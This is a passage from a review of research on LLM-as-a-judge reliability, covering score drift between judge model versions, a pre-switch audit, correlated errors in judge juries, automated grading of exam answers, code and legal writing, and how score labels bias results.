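| P | 8 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 4.8 | 7 |
| Q | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 5.8 | 7 |
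| R | 4 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 7.2 | 7 |

Raising $b$ by 1 adds one point to every score and leaves the order of the proposals unchanged, so adding 1 to the old scores gives the new ones.

Changing the weights to 0.2 for soundness and 0.8 for novelty moves Q above P and puts P and R, which used to tie, 2.4 points apart. No formula can compute the new scores from the old ones alone, because it would have to turn a 6 into both 4.8 and 7.2.

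In the last column the new $g$ is almost flat. It starts from 7 and moves by only a tenth of a point for each point of difference in the total, so the three results are 7, 6.95 and 7. A judge that answers in whole numbers gives a 7 each time. This is a loss of resolution, because the judge still assesses the three proposals differently but gives them the same score.

Zhang and Yang prove when a single conversion rule can turn all the old scores into the new ones while keeping their order. It can if the new weights are the old weights multiplied by some positive number $c$, and the rule is then

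$$h(s) = g_{\text{new}}\big(c\,(g_{\text{old}}^{-1}(s) - b_{\text{old}}) + b_{\text{new}}\big)$$

The rule recovers the weighted sum of the assessments from the old score, then applies the new judge's constant and function. If the new weights are not a multiple of the old ones and the proposals are varied enough, the two judges will order some pairs differently, and any rule that preserves the old order will rank those pairs wrongly.

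Nobody can observe the assessments or the weights directly, so the experiment can identify the kind of change but not which criteria gained or lost weight. The formula also assumes that both versions read a proposal the same way and differ only in how they score it. Zhang and Yang checked this by having another model, DeepSeek V4-flash, compare the old and new judges' written explanations. Where a proposal's score moved by at least a point, the two explanations had the same substance in 46% of cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. In the other cases, the new judge had usually found different faults. This suggests that the formula simplifies a good deal, although the check relied on one LLM that nobody had compared with human coders.

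### What happened in each family

Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, by 0.31 standard deviations on the anchors and 0.33 on a separate pool of 220 proposals. It also distinguished good proposals from bad ones more clearly, with the gap between clean and flawed anchors growing from 1.88 to 3.17 standard deviations. Zhang and Yang classify this as mainly a change of origin.

Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but by only 0.11 on the pool, where the difference could be due to chance. The pool average is small because changes in opposite directions offset each other. Gemma 4 was stricter by 0.80 standard deviations on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, but more lenient by 0.20 on the middle third and by 0.43 on the highest-rated third. Adding or subtracting a constant can't correct for this, because the change reverses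 direction. Even the best straight-line conversion, fitted on the whole pool, removed less than 8% of the variation in how much individual proposals' scores changed.

Much of Gemma's change looks like an improvement. The gap between clean and flawed anchors rose from 1.00 to 3.92 standard deviations, and the new version's scores correlated more strongly with the reviewers' soundness ratings (Spearman 0.59) than the other five judges' scores did (0.29 to 0.35). But even when the new judge is better, combining old scores for some proposals with new scores for others causes problems.

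Gemma 4 tended to favour longer proposals more than its predecessor did. To test whether length itself was the cause, Zhang and Yang took the 24 proposals on which the two versions' disagreement was most unusual and had a neutral model shorten them to about 70% of their length, keeping the technical claims. The disagreement stayed the same. Removing hedges and rhetorical emphasis made no difference either, so the new version seems to respond to something in the content that longer proposals tend to have.

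Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the 300 proposals outside the anchor set the same score. Its average was 0.45 standard deviations higher than its predecessor's, but that hardly matters because 86% of all pairs of proposals are tied. The gap between clean and flawed anchors, already small at 0.73, fell to 0.24.

The collapse affected only the scores. All 252 replies that Zhang and Yang checked were readable, and the explanations were specific to each proposal, with any two sharing on average less than 5% of their three-word sequences. Someone who spot-checked the written reviews would have seen nothing wrong. When the researchers asked for a list of defects and no score, Mistral 3.2 found slightly more in flawed anchors than in clean ones (8.75 against 8.0), whereas its predecessor had found fewer in the flawed ones (11.7 against 12.5). By this measure the new version was better at telling flawed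 anchors from clean ones, but the difference disappeared when it had to give a score.

Changing the temperature did not help. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning helped somewhat, reducing the share of anchors that received the most common score from about 90% to between 50% and 73%, depending on the temperature. But the spread of the scores was still at least 42% smaller than the old version's.

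The collapse did not appear on code either. Zhang and Yang had the same six models review 48 short Python programs, half of which contained a deliberately inserted bug. Mistral 3.2 gave its most common score to only 31% of the programs and separated correct programs from faulty ones almost as well as 3.1 did (1.50 standard deviations against 1.66), but it was 0.79 standard deviations more lenient. Qwen, whose shift on proposals was the most consistent of the three, showed no detectable shift on code. A new version of a judge therefore needs to be tested on the kind of text it will grade.

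### Turnover in the top 30%

Many people use a judge only to pick the best texts. In a pool of 220 proposals, the top 30% is 66, and choosing 66 at random would replace about 70% of any earlier selection. Some of the selection changes even when the same judge scores the pool again, so Zhang and Yang had every judge score it twice.

| Family | Top 30% replaced when the new version takes over | Replaced when the old version rescores | Replaced when the new version rescores |
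|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 37% | 24% | 29% |
| Gemma | 39% | 24% | 11% |
| Mistral | 59% | 38% | 3% |

The new Mistral's figure is only 3% because nearly all its scores are equal and a fixed rule for breaking ties chooses much the same proposals each time, not because it is reliable. The old Mistral's 38% shows that it was already a poor judge. Its two rankings of the same pool had a Kendall's tau of only 0.34.

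Zhang and Yang report that the new version caused turnover, beyond that from ordinary rescoring, of 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. These figures don't match the table, where subtracting the average of the two rescoring columns gives about 11, 22 and 39. An appendix gives the turnover between versions as 34% to 52%, so the two calculations evidently used different selections, and the many ties in Mistral's scores make its figure especially sensitive to such choices. By both calculations, all three replacements changed the selection more than rescoring did. Tau was also lower between versions than when each version rescored the pool itself, at 0.51 compared with 0.70 and 0.82 for Gemma, and 0.61 compared with 0.70 and 0.68 for Qwen.

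Switching to a judge from a different family usually changed the results even more. Across the twelve possible switches between families, average scores differed by up to 1.6 standard deviations, and 40% to 77% of the top group changed.

### Giving both versions the same facts

A newer model may give different scores from its predecessor because it has more knowledge. Qwen 3.6 recognised the papers behind 29% of the proposals it was tested on, compared with 12% for Qwen 3.5. If knowledge explains the difference in scores, giving both versions the same information should remove it.

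Zhang and Yang used a model from another family, phi-4, to write a short list of facts about each proposal, such as which algorithm it modifies and which datasets it uses. Both versions then scored the proposal with the list attached. As a control, they attached lists of true statements that contained no information about the proposal, such as "reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning."

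| Family | Gap with rubric only | Gap with facts about the proposal | Gap with general facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (80 proposals) | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Gemma (48 proposals) | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

The gaps are in standard deviations. In both families, the uninformative lists narrowed the gap more than the informative ones, so any small effect came from the presence of a list, not from its content. Without this control, the 0.08 reduction for Qwen might have looked like evidence that shared knowledge brings the versions closer. Over both families, the facts narrowed the gap by an estimated 0.06 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.16.

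In the formula, facts can change only the assessments $z$. If the two versions differ in how they weight the criteria or convert the total into a score, their scores will differ even when both have the same information.

The test was limited because its lists supplied background, while the scores were supposed to depend on flaws. Zhang and Yang had kept the lists free of evaluation, so the lists touched on only about 5% of the weaknesses that reviewers had confirmed. A second test attached short lists of actual defects from the reviewers' findings. These lists narrowed the gap on flawed proposals by 0.18 standard deviations, but the interval just included zero, and a pre-registered follow-up with Mistral found no benefit. Evidence written by experts might work better, but nobody has tried it.

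The defect lists did also show that the older version, Qwen 3.5, was much easier to sway with wrong criticism that sounded authoritative. When Zhang and Yang attached a list from another proposal to clean proposals, Qwen 3.5 lowered its scores by 0.95 points and Qwen 3.6 by only 0.30.

### An audit before the switch

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls, in which the old and new judges score the same anchors before the new one goes into use. The anchors must come from the same field as the real texts and include both clean and flawed examples. The audit then asks three questions in order:

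| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the new judge lost resolution? | Over half the texts get the same score, or clean and flawed texts are less than 0.30 standard deviations apart | Withhold the new judge |
| Has the order changed? | Kendall's tau between versions is lower than each version's tau with itself | Rescore the texts, or keep the old judge |
| Has only the origin moved? | The versions disagree on more than 10% of pass or fail decisions | Calibrate on the anchors |

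Resolution comes first because calibration is useless when nearly all the scores are the same. The share of scores at the most common value is a more dependable warning sign of poor resolution than the separation test, which flagged the collapsed Mistral only 51% of the time when Zhang and Yang resampled the anchors.

About 24 anchors were enough for judges that still worked properly, provided the researchers deliberately chose both clean and flawed ones. With eight anchors picked at random, 62% of the draws could not be used to measure the separation.

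Zhang and Yang formalised the audit's thresholds after seeing part of the data from the three families, so they then tried it on two new pairs of hosted models. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors, and still separated clean from flawed proposals well (3.11, compared with 3.52 for GPT-5.4). With a pass mark of 6, the two disagreed on 12.5% of decisions, so the recommendation was to calibrate. DeepSeek V4-pro was more lenient than V4-flash, a cheaper model from the same company, by 0.42 standard deviations on the same anchors. They disagreed on 16.7% of decisions, and the recommendation was again to calibrate.

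For the GPT pair, Zhang and Yang also scored the full pool of 220. The shift was 0.73 standard deviations and the disagreement 33%, so the estimate from the anchors was in the right direction but too small. For Gemma, it was too large. Calibration on the anchors reduced the GPT pair's disagreement from 33% to 19%. It could not improve the choice of the top 30%, because it preserves the order of the proposals. Zhang and Yang did not repeat this step for DeepSeek, so the benefit of calibrating that pair is unknown.

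The trial is less convincing on order. It applied only the thresholds for separation and for pass or fail decisions. On the full pool, tau was 0.66 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, compared with 0.82 for GPT-5.5 against itself. On the anchors, tau between the two versions was also lower than for either version against itself. By the audit's own second question, the order had changed and the texts should have been rescored. The same is true of Qwen, which Zhang and Yang treat as a case for calibration. The rule sets no minimum size for a change in order, so a slight reordering counts as much as a severe one. In practice, the choice between calibrating and rescoring may depend more on how the scores are used. A shifted pass mark is worth calibrating even if a few texts have changed places, while picking the best texts requires new scores.

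This kind of audit needs fixed texts, which a company using a judge to monitor a chatbot doesn't have. *Who Drifted* (2026) develops statistical tests to distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the system it grades. The researchers tried the tests on a judge they had replaced with a smaller model and on one they had given a harsher prompt.

### Whether an upgrade makes a judge more accurate

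Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, studied upgrading a judge to a larger model, from Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters to versions with 4, 14 and 32 billion, and to a later release, from MiniMax-M2 through M2.1 and M2.5 to M2.7. They measured the judges' accuracy against existing labels on three sets of paired answers and one set of single answers.

Only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters in Qwen3 brought a clear gain. Accuracy on LLMBar, a set of 419 adversarial pairs, rose from 46.3%, no better than chance, to 61.7%. The gain on a sample of human votes from Chatbot Arena was also significant. None of the other 16 comparisons between neighbouring versions was significant after correction for the number of tests, and no MiniMax release differed from the one before by more than 2.2 percentage points.

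Later upgrades may still help, because a few hundred examples can't reliably detect a gain of two points, and several small gains may add up. Qwen3, for example, reached 67.8% on LLMBar at 32 billion parameters. But on PandaLM, another set of pairs, its score fell from 77.9% at the smallest size to 76.9% at the largest. No judge was best on every dataset. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, led on LLMBar with 90.0%, MiniMax-M2.7 led on PandaLM, and Xiaomi's mimo-v2-pro led on the Arena sample.

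Stronger judges were also less sensitive to the order of the two answers. On LLMBar, swapping the answers changed 32% of verdicts for the smallest Qwen3 model and 12% to 15% for the MiniMax models.

Results for newer judges are also mixed. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging Tasks?* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) compared 22 models on data from Dialpad, a business phone company. They included GPT-5.6-Luna and its successor, GPT-6-Luna, both low-cost OpenAI models. The paper measured agreement with the verdicts of a stronger model, GPT-6.1-Sol, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

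| Task | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two summaries or lists of action items | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Rating them one at a time | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Grading an AI agent's handling of a support case | 0.78 | 0.58 |

The new version agreed more with the standard on summaries and much less on support cases, where its average error on a five-point scale rose from 0.48 to 0.88 points. Average agreement across all the tasks and two reference judges fell only from 0.59 to 0.58, so these changes would be missed by looking at the overall average alone. Agreement with a model is weaker evidence than agreement with people, particularly when the model comes from the same company. But all three changes went in the same directions when Laskar and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the standard, although the gain on single ratings was only 0.01.

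Recent models also still differ widely in how severely they grade. On a 1-to-5 scale for the completeness of a summary, Claude Haiku 5.5's scores averaged 0.65 points below GPT-6.1-Sol's, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's averaged 0.74 points above GPT-6.1-Sol's.

Some evaluations give nearly the same results with a different judge. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems for robots recognise and respond to danger, used GPT-5 as its judge. Replacing GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 5 or Gemini 3.7 Flash changed the accuracy of five tested models by at most 1.5 percentage points, and the same model still ranked first. The judges had reference answers and specific checks, which probably left them much less room to apply their own standards than they would have when scoring a research proposal.

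Research proposals may be especially hard to judge. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers had preferred. On 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human. When models have this much trouble judging proposals, it is not surprising that two versions produce different rankings.

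### Juries of judges

Letting several judges vote reduces dependence on any single version. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. The gain comes from cases where two correct judges outvote a wrong one, which are less common when the judges tend to be wrong about the same texts.

Yang and colleagues measured how much. They drew several verdicts from the same model at temperature 0.7 and estimated the correlation between the errors, $\rho$, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 when all the votes are right or wrong together. Their model of a jury gives each text its own probability $q$ of a correct vote, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1:

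$$q \sim \text{Beta}(ps,\ (1-p)s), \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

Here $p$ is the accuracy of a single vote. When $\rho$ is close to 1, $s$ is close to 0 and most texts have a $q$ near 0 or 1, so the judge gets them nearly always wrong or nearly always right, and asking again changes little. With $p = 0.7$ and $\rho = 0.7$, a jury of three is right only 70.4% of the time.

The measured correlations on LLMBar were 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3. A calculation that assumed independent errors missed the juries' actual accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points, while one corrected for the correlations missed by 0.8. The smallest Qwen3 model was 46.3% accurate with one vote and 48.2% with five. Voting could not have helped it much anyway, because voting only improves accuracy when a judge is right more often than not.

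Mixing different models would seem the obvious remedy, but the mixed juries that Yang and colleagues tried also did worse than independent errors would predict. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts a number on the problem for a panel of nine models. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

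$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The panel was unanimous on those items, so checking for disagreement would not have caught the mistakes.

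## Marking exam answers, code and legal writing

A Linux command or a short program either does what the question asked or doesn't, whereas research proposals and school essays have no single right answer. One might therefore expect judges to agree more closely on commands and programs, and to give them fewer middling marks.

### Linux commands

*Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,200 answers by second-year computer engineering students to a 16-question exam. Most answers were a command or a short chain of commands, worth 0.25 to 1.25 points. Three instructors independently marked every answer, using a rubric that listed accepted solutions, common mistakes and the deduction for each. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.0 Pro and GLM-5 then marked the same answers in steps of 0.05 points,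 once with a basic prompt and once with the instructors' rubric.

The table counts the marks as shares of the maximum for each question. The models' figures are for the prompt with the rubric.

| Marker | Near 0% | In between | 90% or more | Average exam grade out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructors | 334 | 345 | 521 | 5.41 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 330 | 383 | 487 | 5.39 |
| GLM-5 | 319 | 456 | 425 | 5.00 |
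| GPT-5.2 | 223 | 536 | 441 | 5.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 239 | 580 | 381 | 5.05 |

Every marker's scores cluster at the top and bottom of the scale, as expected when most commands either work or fail. Claude gave about half marks to 181 answers and GLM to 173, compared with 133 for the instructors. GPT gave about half marks to 121 and spread its other partial marks across the whole range.

GPT gave 111 fewer scores near zero than the instructors did and 80 fewer near the maximum, but these differences cancel out, so its average is almost identical to theirs. Gemini matched both the instructors' average and their distribution of scores, and it agreed with them most closely on individual answers.

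The models made some errors because they marked each answer separately, whereas the instructors knew what the student had done earlier. If a student created a file under an unexpected name in one question and used it correctly in the next, the models tended to mark the second answer down because it didn't match the reference solution.

### Half marks for short programs

In *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment*, Jukiewicz (2025) had eighteen models grade 6,081 answers from four years of an introductory programming course for cognitive science students. The prompt told each model to solve the problem itself, compare its solution with the student's, and give the student's answer one of three marks: incorrect (0), almost correct (0.5) or correct (1).

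| Marker | Share given 0 | Share given 0.5 | Share given 1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 18% | 18% | 63% | 0.726 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 21% | 36% | 43% | 0.608 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23% | 51% | 26% | 0.515 |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 17% | 42% | 0.511 |
| GPT-5 | 48% | 22% | 30% | 0.414 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 59% | 13% | 28% | 0.346 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 69% | 4% | 27% | 0.290 |

(The teachers' first two shares follow from their mean and their 3,854 full marks.)

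GPT-4.1-nano almost always gave either full marks or zero, while GPT-4o-mini gave half marks to about half the answers. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had nearly the same mean score, but GPT-4o-mini gave half marks three times as often. A student would therefore probably score higher with GPT-4o-mini if their program partly worked, and higher with GPT-4o if it fully worked.

All 18 models were stricter than the teachers, and none agreed with them closely. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two markers always give the same mark, ranged from 0.20 to 0.47. When Jukiewicz compared each model with the most common grade among the 18, it rose to 0.60–0.89. The teachers may have been generous or tired, or the models may share the same mistakes. Running the programs against a set of tests would have helped decide between these explanations.

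The gap between the models' scores and the teachers' scores on the programming exam is surprisingly large compared with the gap on the Linux exam. With the rubric, the four models grading the Linux exam gave scores that averaged at most 4% of the scale below the instructors' scores. The models grading the programming exam gave scores that averaged 12% to 44% of the scale below the teachers' scores, although both exams consisted of short pieces of code.

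### A legal exam and a finance exam

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, November 2025) reported that GPT-4o marked legal writing far too leniently. Candidates for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts, must write a judgment on a set case. The researchers had GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the small Polish model Bielik each write one. The official examining committee marked the results, and so did GPT-4o, which received the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. The scores below are for GPT-4.1, Claude and Bielik, in that order.

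| Criterion | Maximum | Committee | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment | 20 | 18, 10, 1 | 15, 18, 15 |
| Legal provisions | 30 | 0, 0, 0 | 28, 28, 28 |
| Analysis of the facts | 30 | 5, 8, 4 | 27, 27, 25 |
| Logic | 10 | 7, 5, 0 | 10, 9, 9 |
| Language (four criteria) | 10 | 7, 7, 3 | 8, 8, 8 |
| Total | 100 | 37, 30, 8 | 88, 90, 85 |

The committee scored all three texts below the pass mark of 50, while GPT-4o scored them well above it. The committee found that the texts cited provisions that didn't exist and real ones that had nothing to do with the case, yet GPT-4o gave each text 28 points out of 30 for its use of the law. GPT-4o also gave the texts nearly the same score, so subtracting the average gap of 63 points wouldn't reproduce the committee's scores. Bielik would get 22 points instead of 8, and GPT-4.1 would get 25 instead of 37.

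Three texts about one case are too few to show that language models mark legal writing leniently, and *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, provides evidence against it. GPT-5.4-mini's average mark was only 0.01 raw points below that of human reviewers who marked blind. Its marks for individual solutions were still off by 10.8 raw points on average, with generous and harsh errors roughly balanced.

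In finance, by contrast, the model judge gave lower marks than the human grader. *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on 43 essay questions from mock papers for the last of the three Chartered Financial Analyst exams, which investment professionals take. One certified human grader and GPT-4.1 each marked all 989 answers. The human's marks averaged 68.4 out of 100, and GPT-4.1's averaged 62.8.

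GPT-4.1 and the human marker gave the same mark to about 70% of the answers. Agreement was easier to reach because GPT-4.1 could give only whole marks and the average question was worth 3.5 points. GPT-4.1 marked the answers of 20 of the 23 models more strictly than the human did. The largest gap, 14.1 points, was on its own answers, so there is no sign that it favoured them.

The grading prompt may explain much of this strictness. Its instructions to GPT-4.1 were to be strict, follow the grading details exactly and give no subjective partial credit. Shetty and colleagues suggest this as one possible cause. Another is that the reference answers were shorter than most of the models' essays.

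Changing one word in the prompt can have a larger effect than the 5.6-point gap in the finance study. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) had models mark the same computer-science exam answers with different adjectives describing the grader. With neutral wording, GLM-4-32B's average error was 2.85. With "strict" it rose to 9.66, nearly all from marks being too low, and with "lenient" it was 5.33, mostly from marks being too high. "Rigorous" made almost no difference to this model but made Gemma 3 27B somewhat stricter.

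### A live examiner and a second reading

In *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, Challen and Zilles (2026) built an exam in which students type answers to an AI interviewer. A second AI, the evaluator, is hidden from the student. It has the rubric, updates its assessment after every message and tells the interviewer what to ask next. Both AIs ran on GPT-5.2. Eleven students in an AI literacy course at the University of Illinois made 41 attempts, of which 40 received a mark. None counted towards their course grade.

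The original grades were excellent (20 attempts), satisfactory (10), needs improvement (5) and unsatisfactory (5). After the course, Challen and Zilles had Claude Fable 5 grade the transcripts. It graded only two attempts as excellent and agreed exactly with the original grade on 35% of all attempts.

Claude gave harsher marks than GPT, but the two evaluators followed different procedures. Claude read each finished conversation from start to end, while the original GPT evaluator had based its final grade on assessments made during the conversation. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the difference came from the model and how much from the procedure.

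Challen and Zilles also had GPT-5.2 grade the finished transcripts. Its new grades matched Claude's exactly on 65% of attempts and were within one level on 39 of 40. Both sets of new grades matched the original ones only about a third of the time, so most of the difference came from the procedure. Claude never graded turn by turn, so nobody knows whether it would have been as generous as GPT-5.2 doing so. The paper also doesn't report how often each model matches its own grades when it repeats the grading, so some of the remaining disagreement between the two models may be noise.

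The rubric gives full credit only for knowledge that students volunteer, and partial credit if the interviewer has to ask a pointed question to get the answer. The live evaluator often missed this distinction. The researchers reproduced the fault with a simulated student that knew everything but revealed only one fact per question. The live system graded it "excellent", although it deserved "satisfactory" at most. The evaluator had put terms from the reference answer into its guidance for the interviewer, which gave the student hints, and had then given full credit for the replies. A reading of the whole transcript lowered the grade to "needs improvement".

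The two authors marked ten transcripts themselves, chosen to include many disputed cases, without looking at the AI grades. They agreed exactly on six, and the two AI readings of the finished transcripts agreed on seven. One author was more lenient than both AI readings, while the other, who had written the rubric, was stricter. The live evaluator's grades fell at the lenient end of the range, but ten transcripts are too few to tell which grades were right.

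### What may drive the differences

One possible explanation is that judges do better when an answer can be checked. The best early evidence comes from *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024), which tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with human ratings, including translation, conversation, summaries, recipes and toxic language. GPT-4o's rank correlation with the human ratings ranged from 0.17 for one set of Chinese-to-English translations to 0.82 for solutions to school maths problems. Judges have improved since then, but their relative performance still depends on the material. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which included models released up to April 2026, found that a judge's rank could shift by as many as 14 places from one benchmark to another.

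Four of the JUDGE-BENCH datasets come from the same collection of step-by-step reasoning, so they can be compared more closely. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.82 for maths but 0.49 to 0.57 for reading comprehension, common sense and logical inference. This supports the explanation, though maths solutions may also vary more in quality, which alone would raise the correlation.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 judge designs, which averaged 96.5% accuracy on a task that involved classifying answers. But on ambiguous items, where the answer doesn't settle the verdict and the judge's own standard matters most, two designs that differed only in the model disagreed 36.5% of the time.

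Work that is easy to check is easier to judge only if the judge actually checks it. The programming judges disagreed widely about code, even though code can easily be checked by running it. Their prompt asked them to compare solutions, not to run them, so they had to work out from reading whether a program would succeed. In the Polish exam, GPT-4o missed the false citations, although anyone with a copy of the statute could have looked up whether an article existed.

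Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues sorted the Linux questions into four levels of difficulty, from displaying information to managing processes. Their figures don't support their conclusion that agreement with the instructors falls steadily as the level rises. With the rubric, Gemini's agreement fell only from 0.894 at the lowest level to 0.883 at the highest. Claude's and GLM's agreement was lowest at the second level and then rose again.

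The definition of partial credit explains more of the results. Jukiewicz describes when a program counts as almost correct, but the published prompt contains only the label, and the share of half marks ranged from 4% to 51%. In the finance study, the prompt restricted partial credit, and the judge was stricter than the human. In the Polish exam, GPT-4o had a maximum score and short description for each criterion, but no instruction on how many points to deduct for an invented article.

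Only the Linux study changed the rubric while keeping the answers and models the same. Without a rubric, all four models graded more strictly than the instructors, with average grades of 4.61 to 4.98. The rubric raised every model's average and improved its agreement with the instructors on individual answers, but its effect on the distribution of grades varied by model. Claude gave 181 half marks with the rubric and 90 without it, compared with the instructors' 133. GPT's largest change was in top marks, which rose from 319 to 441.

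Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues conclude that the rubric mattered more than the choice of model, but the margin is small. The rubric raised the intraclass correlation by 0.051 to 0.068, and the best and worst models were 0.050 apart without the rubric. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the list of deductions. According to the paper's description, the second prompt also added the correct answer, but the first prompt as printed already has a place for it.

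In the Polish exam, GPT-4o gave the three texts a total of 188 points more than the committee did. The number of criteria explains little of this gap, because 146 of those points came from just two criteria, legal provisions and facts, and only 7 came from the four language criteria. GPT-4o was too generous on nearly all the criteria, so its errors added up. If it had been too harsh on some, the errors might have cancelled out and made the total look accurate.

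The rule for combining marks can matter more than how many marks there are. The chat exams had several parts, and the official rule based the overall grade on the weakest one. One author averaged the parts instead, which partly explains why the authors' grades for one transcript were two levels apart. Recalculating the grades with the same rule halved their disagreement. Under the official rule, misjudging a single part can lower the whole grade, whereas averaging reduces the effect.

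### Why separate studies cannot isolate the task

The five grading studies differ in much more than the task:

| Texts | Judge | Guidance on partial credit | Human reference | Judge's average compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux commands, by students | Four models | List of deductions | Three instructors | Slightly lower |
| Short programs, by students | 18 models | The label "almost correct" | Course teachers | Lower |
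| Legal judgments, by models | GPT-4o | Maximum for each criterion | Examining committee | Much higher |
| Finance essays, by models | GPT-4.1 | No subjective partial credit | One certified grader | Lower |
| Chat exams, by students | GPT-5.2 | Depends on how much help the student needed | The two authors, on ten transcripts | At the lenient end |

The contrast between law and finance may come from the judges' models or prompts. The legal judge was GPT-4o, while the finance judge was GPT-4.1 with a prompt that demanded strictness. A strict prompt might have lowered the legal scores, and a neutral one might have made the finance judge lenient. Whether a person or a model wrote the text is a less likely cause, since models wrote both the judgments and the essays. It may matter elsewhere, though. In *BenGER*, the judge's correlation with the reviewers on whether the result was correct was 0.76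 for solutions by people and 0.62 for solutions by models.

Studies also differ in whose ratings they use as the human reference, and the same judge can look accurate or useless depending on that choice. Bavaresco and colleagues found that models correlated more strongly with non-experts than with experts, but the two groups had rated different datasets. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found the opposite on 1,600 news summaries that both groups had rated. Qwen2.5-32B had an average correlation of 0.55 with three experts and 0.04 with five crowdworkers.

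Each crowdworker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the others, so the ratings were not random, but the crowdworkers seem to have been rating something different from what the experts rated. Their scores varied with the news article but hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary, while the experts' scores depended strongly on the system. These results come from one dataset, and the experts had the advantage of a second round in which they could see one another's scores.

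Even JUDGE-BENCH, which put every dataset through the same general procedure, doesn't isolate the effect of the task. Bavaresco and colleagues reused the human raters' instructions where available, so the prompt and the scale changed with the dataset. They also replaced unusable replies with random ratings, which lowers agreement most on subjects where models tend to refuse or explain instead of giving a rating, such as medical safety. They measured correlation and agreement, which don't show whether a judge was more lenient on one task than on another.

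A better test would give the same judges several kinds of text, with the same scale and procedure and equally detailed rubrics. Zhang and Yang's comparison of research proposals and code came closer to this, and Mistral's scores collapsed only on the proposals. Some differences between rubrics would remain, because a rubric for Linux commands can't be used to mark a legal judgment.

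## Letter grades and Roman numerals in place of digits

Each level of a rubric has a name and a description, and researchers can change the name without changing the description. The best answers might get a 5, an A or a v for meeting the same standard. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) tested whether the choice of names affects scores. They work at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, where they had used a judge to grade an assistant that gives financial advice. When they added one example of an answer worth 4 points to the prompt, the scores of unrelated answers shifted, so they looked for other details that might have the same effect.

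### Five levels with three sets of labels

The judge in this study reads an instruction, an answer and a rubric describing five levels, then writes feedback followed by a score. The normal prompt labels the levels 1 to 5. Li and colleagues relabelled them E to A in one variant and i to v in another, and kept the descriptions. They also adapted the instructions, because the normal prompt asks for a whole number.

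Five judges scored answers from four benchmarks: BiGGen Bench (2,780 answers), FLASK (2,001), MT-Bench (320) and Vicuna Bench (320). Only the BiGGen Bench and FLASK answers had human scores.

To compare two sets of labels, Li and colleagues convert the letters and numerals back to 1 to 5 and calculate two measures. The flip rate is the share of answers whose score changes, and the mean absolute deviation (MAD) is the average size of the change, counting unchanged scores as 0:

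$$\text{FR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[s'_i \neq s_i] \qquad\qquad \text{MAD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|s'_i - s_i|$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of answer $i$ with digits, $s'_i$ is its score with the other labels, and the bracketed term is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Suppose a judge scores five answers 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5 with digits, and C, A, B, B and A with letters. The letters convert to 3, 5, 4, 4 and 5. Two of the five scores differ by one point, so the flip rate is 40% and the MAD is 0.4. The distribution is the same in both formats, with one 3, two 4s and two 5s.

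The table gives the flip rates in percent, for letters first and then for Roman numerals.

| Judge | BiGGen Bench | FLASK | MT-Bench | Vicuna Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.2 / 16.5 | 18.2 / 15.9 | 19.7 / 23.1 | 19.4 / 15.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19.9 / 19.5 | 18.1 / 17.9 | 17.8 / 20.0 | 26.3 / 25.0 |
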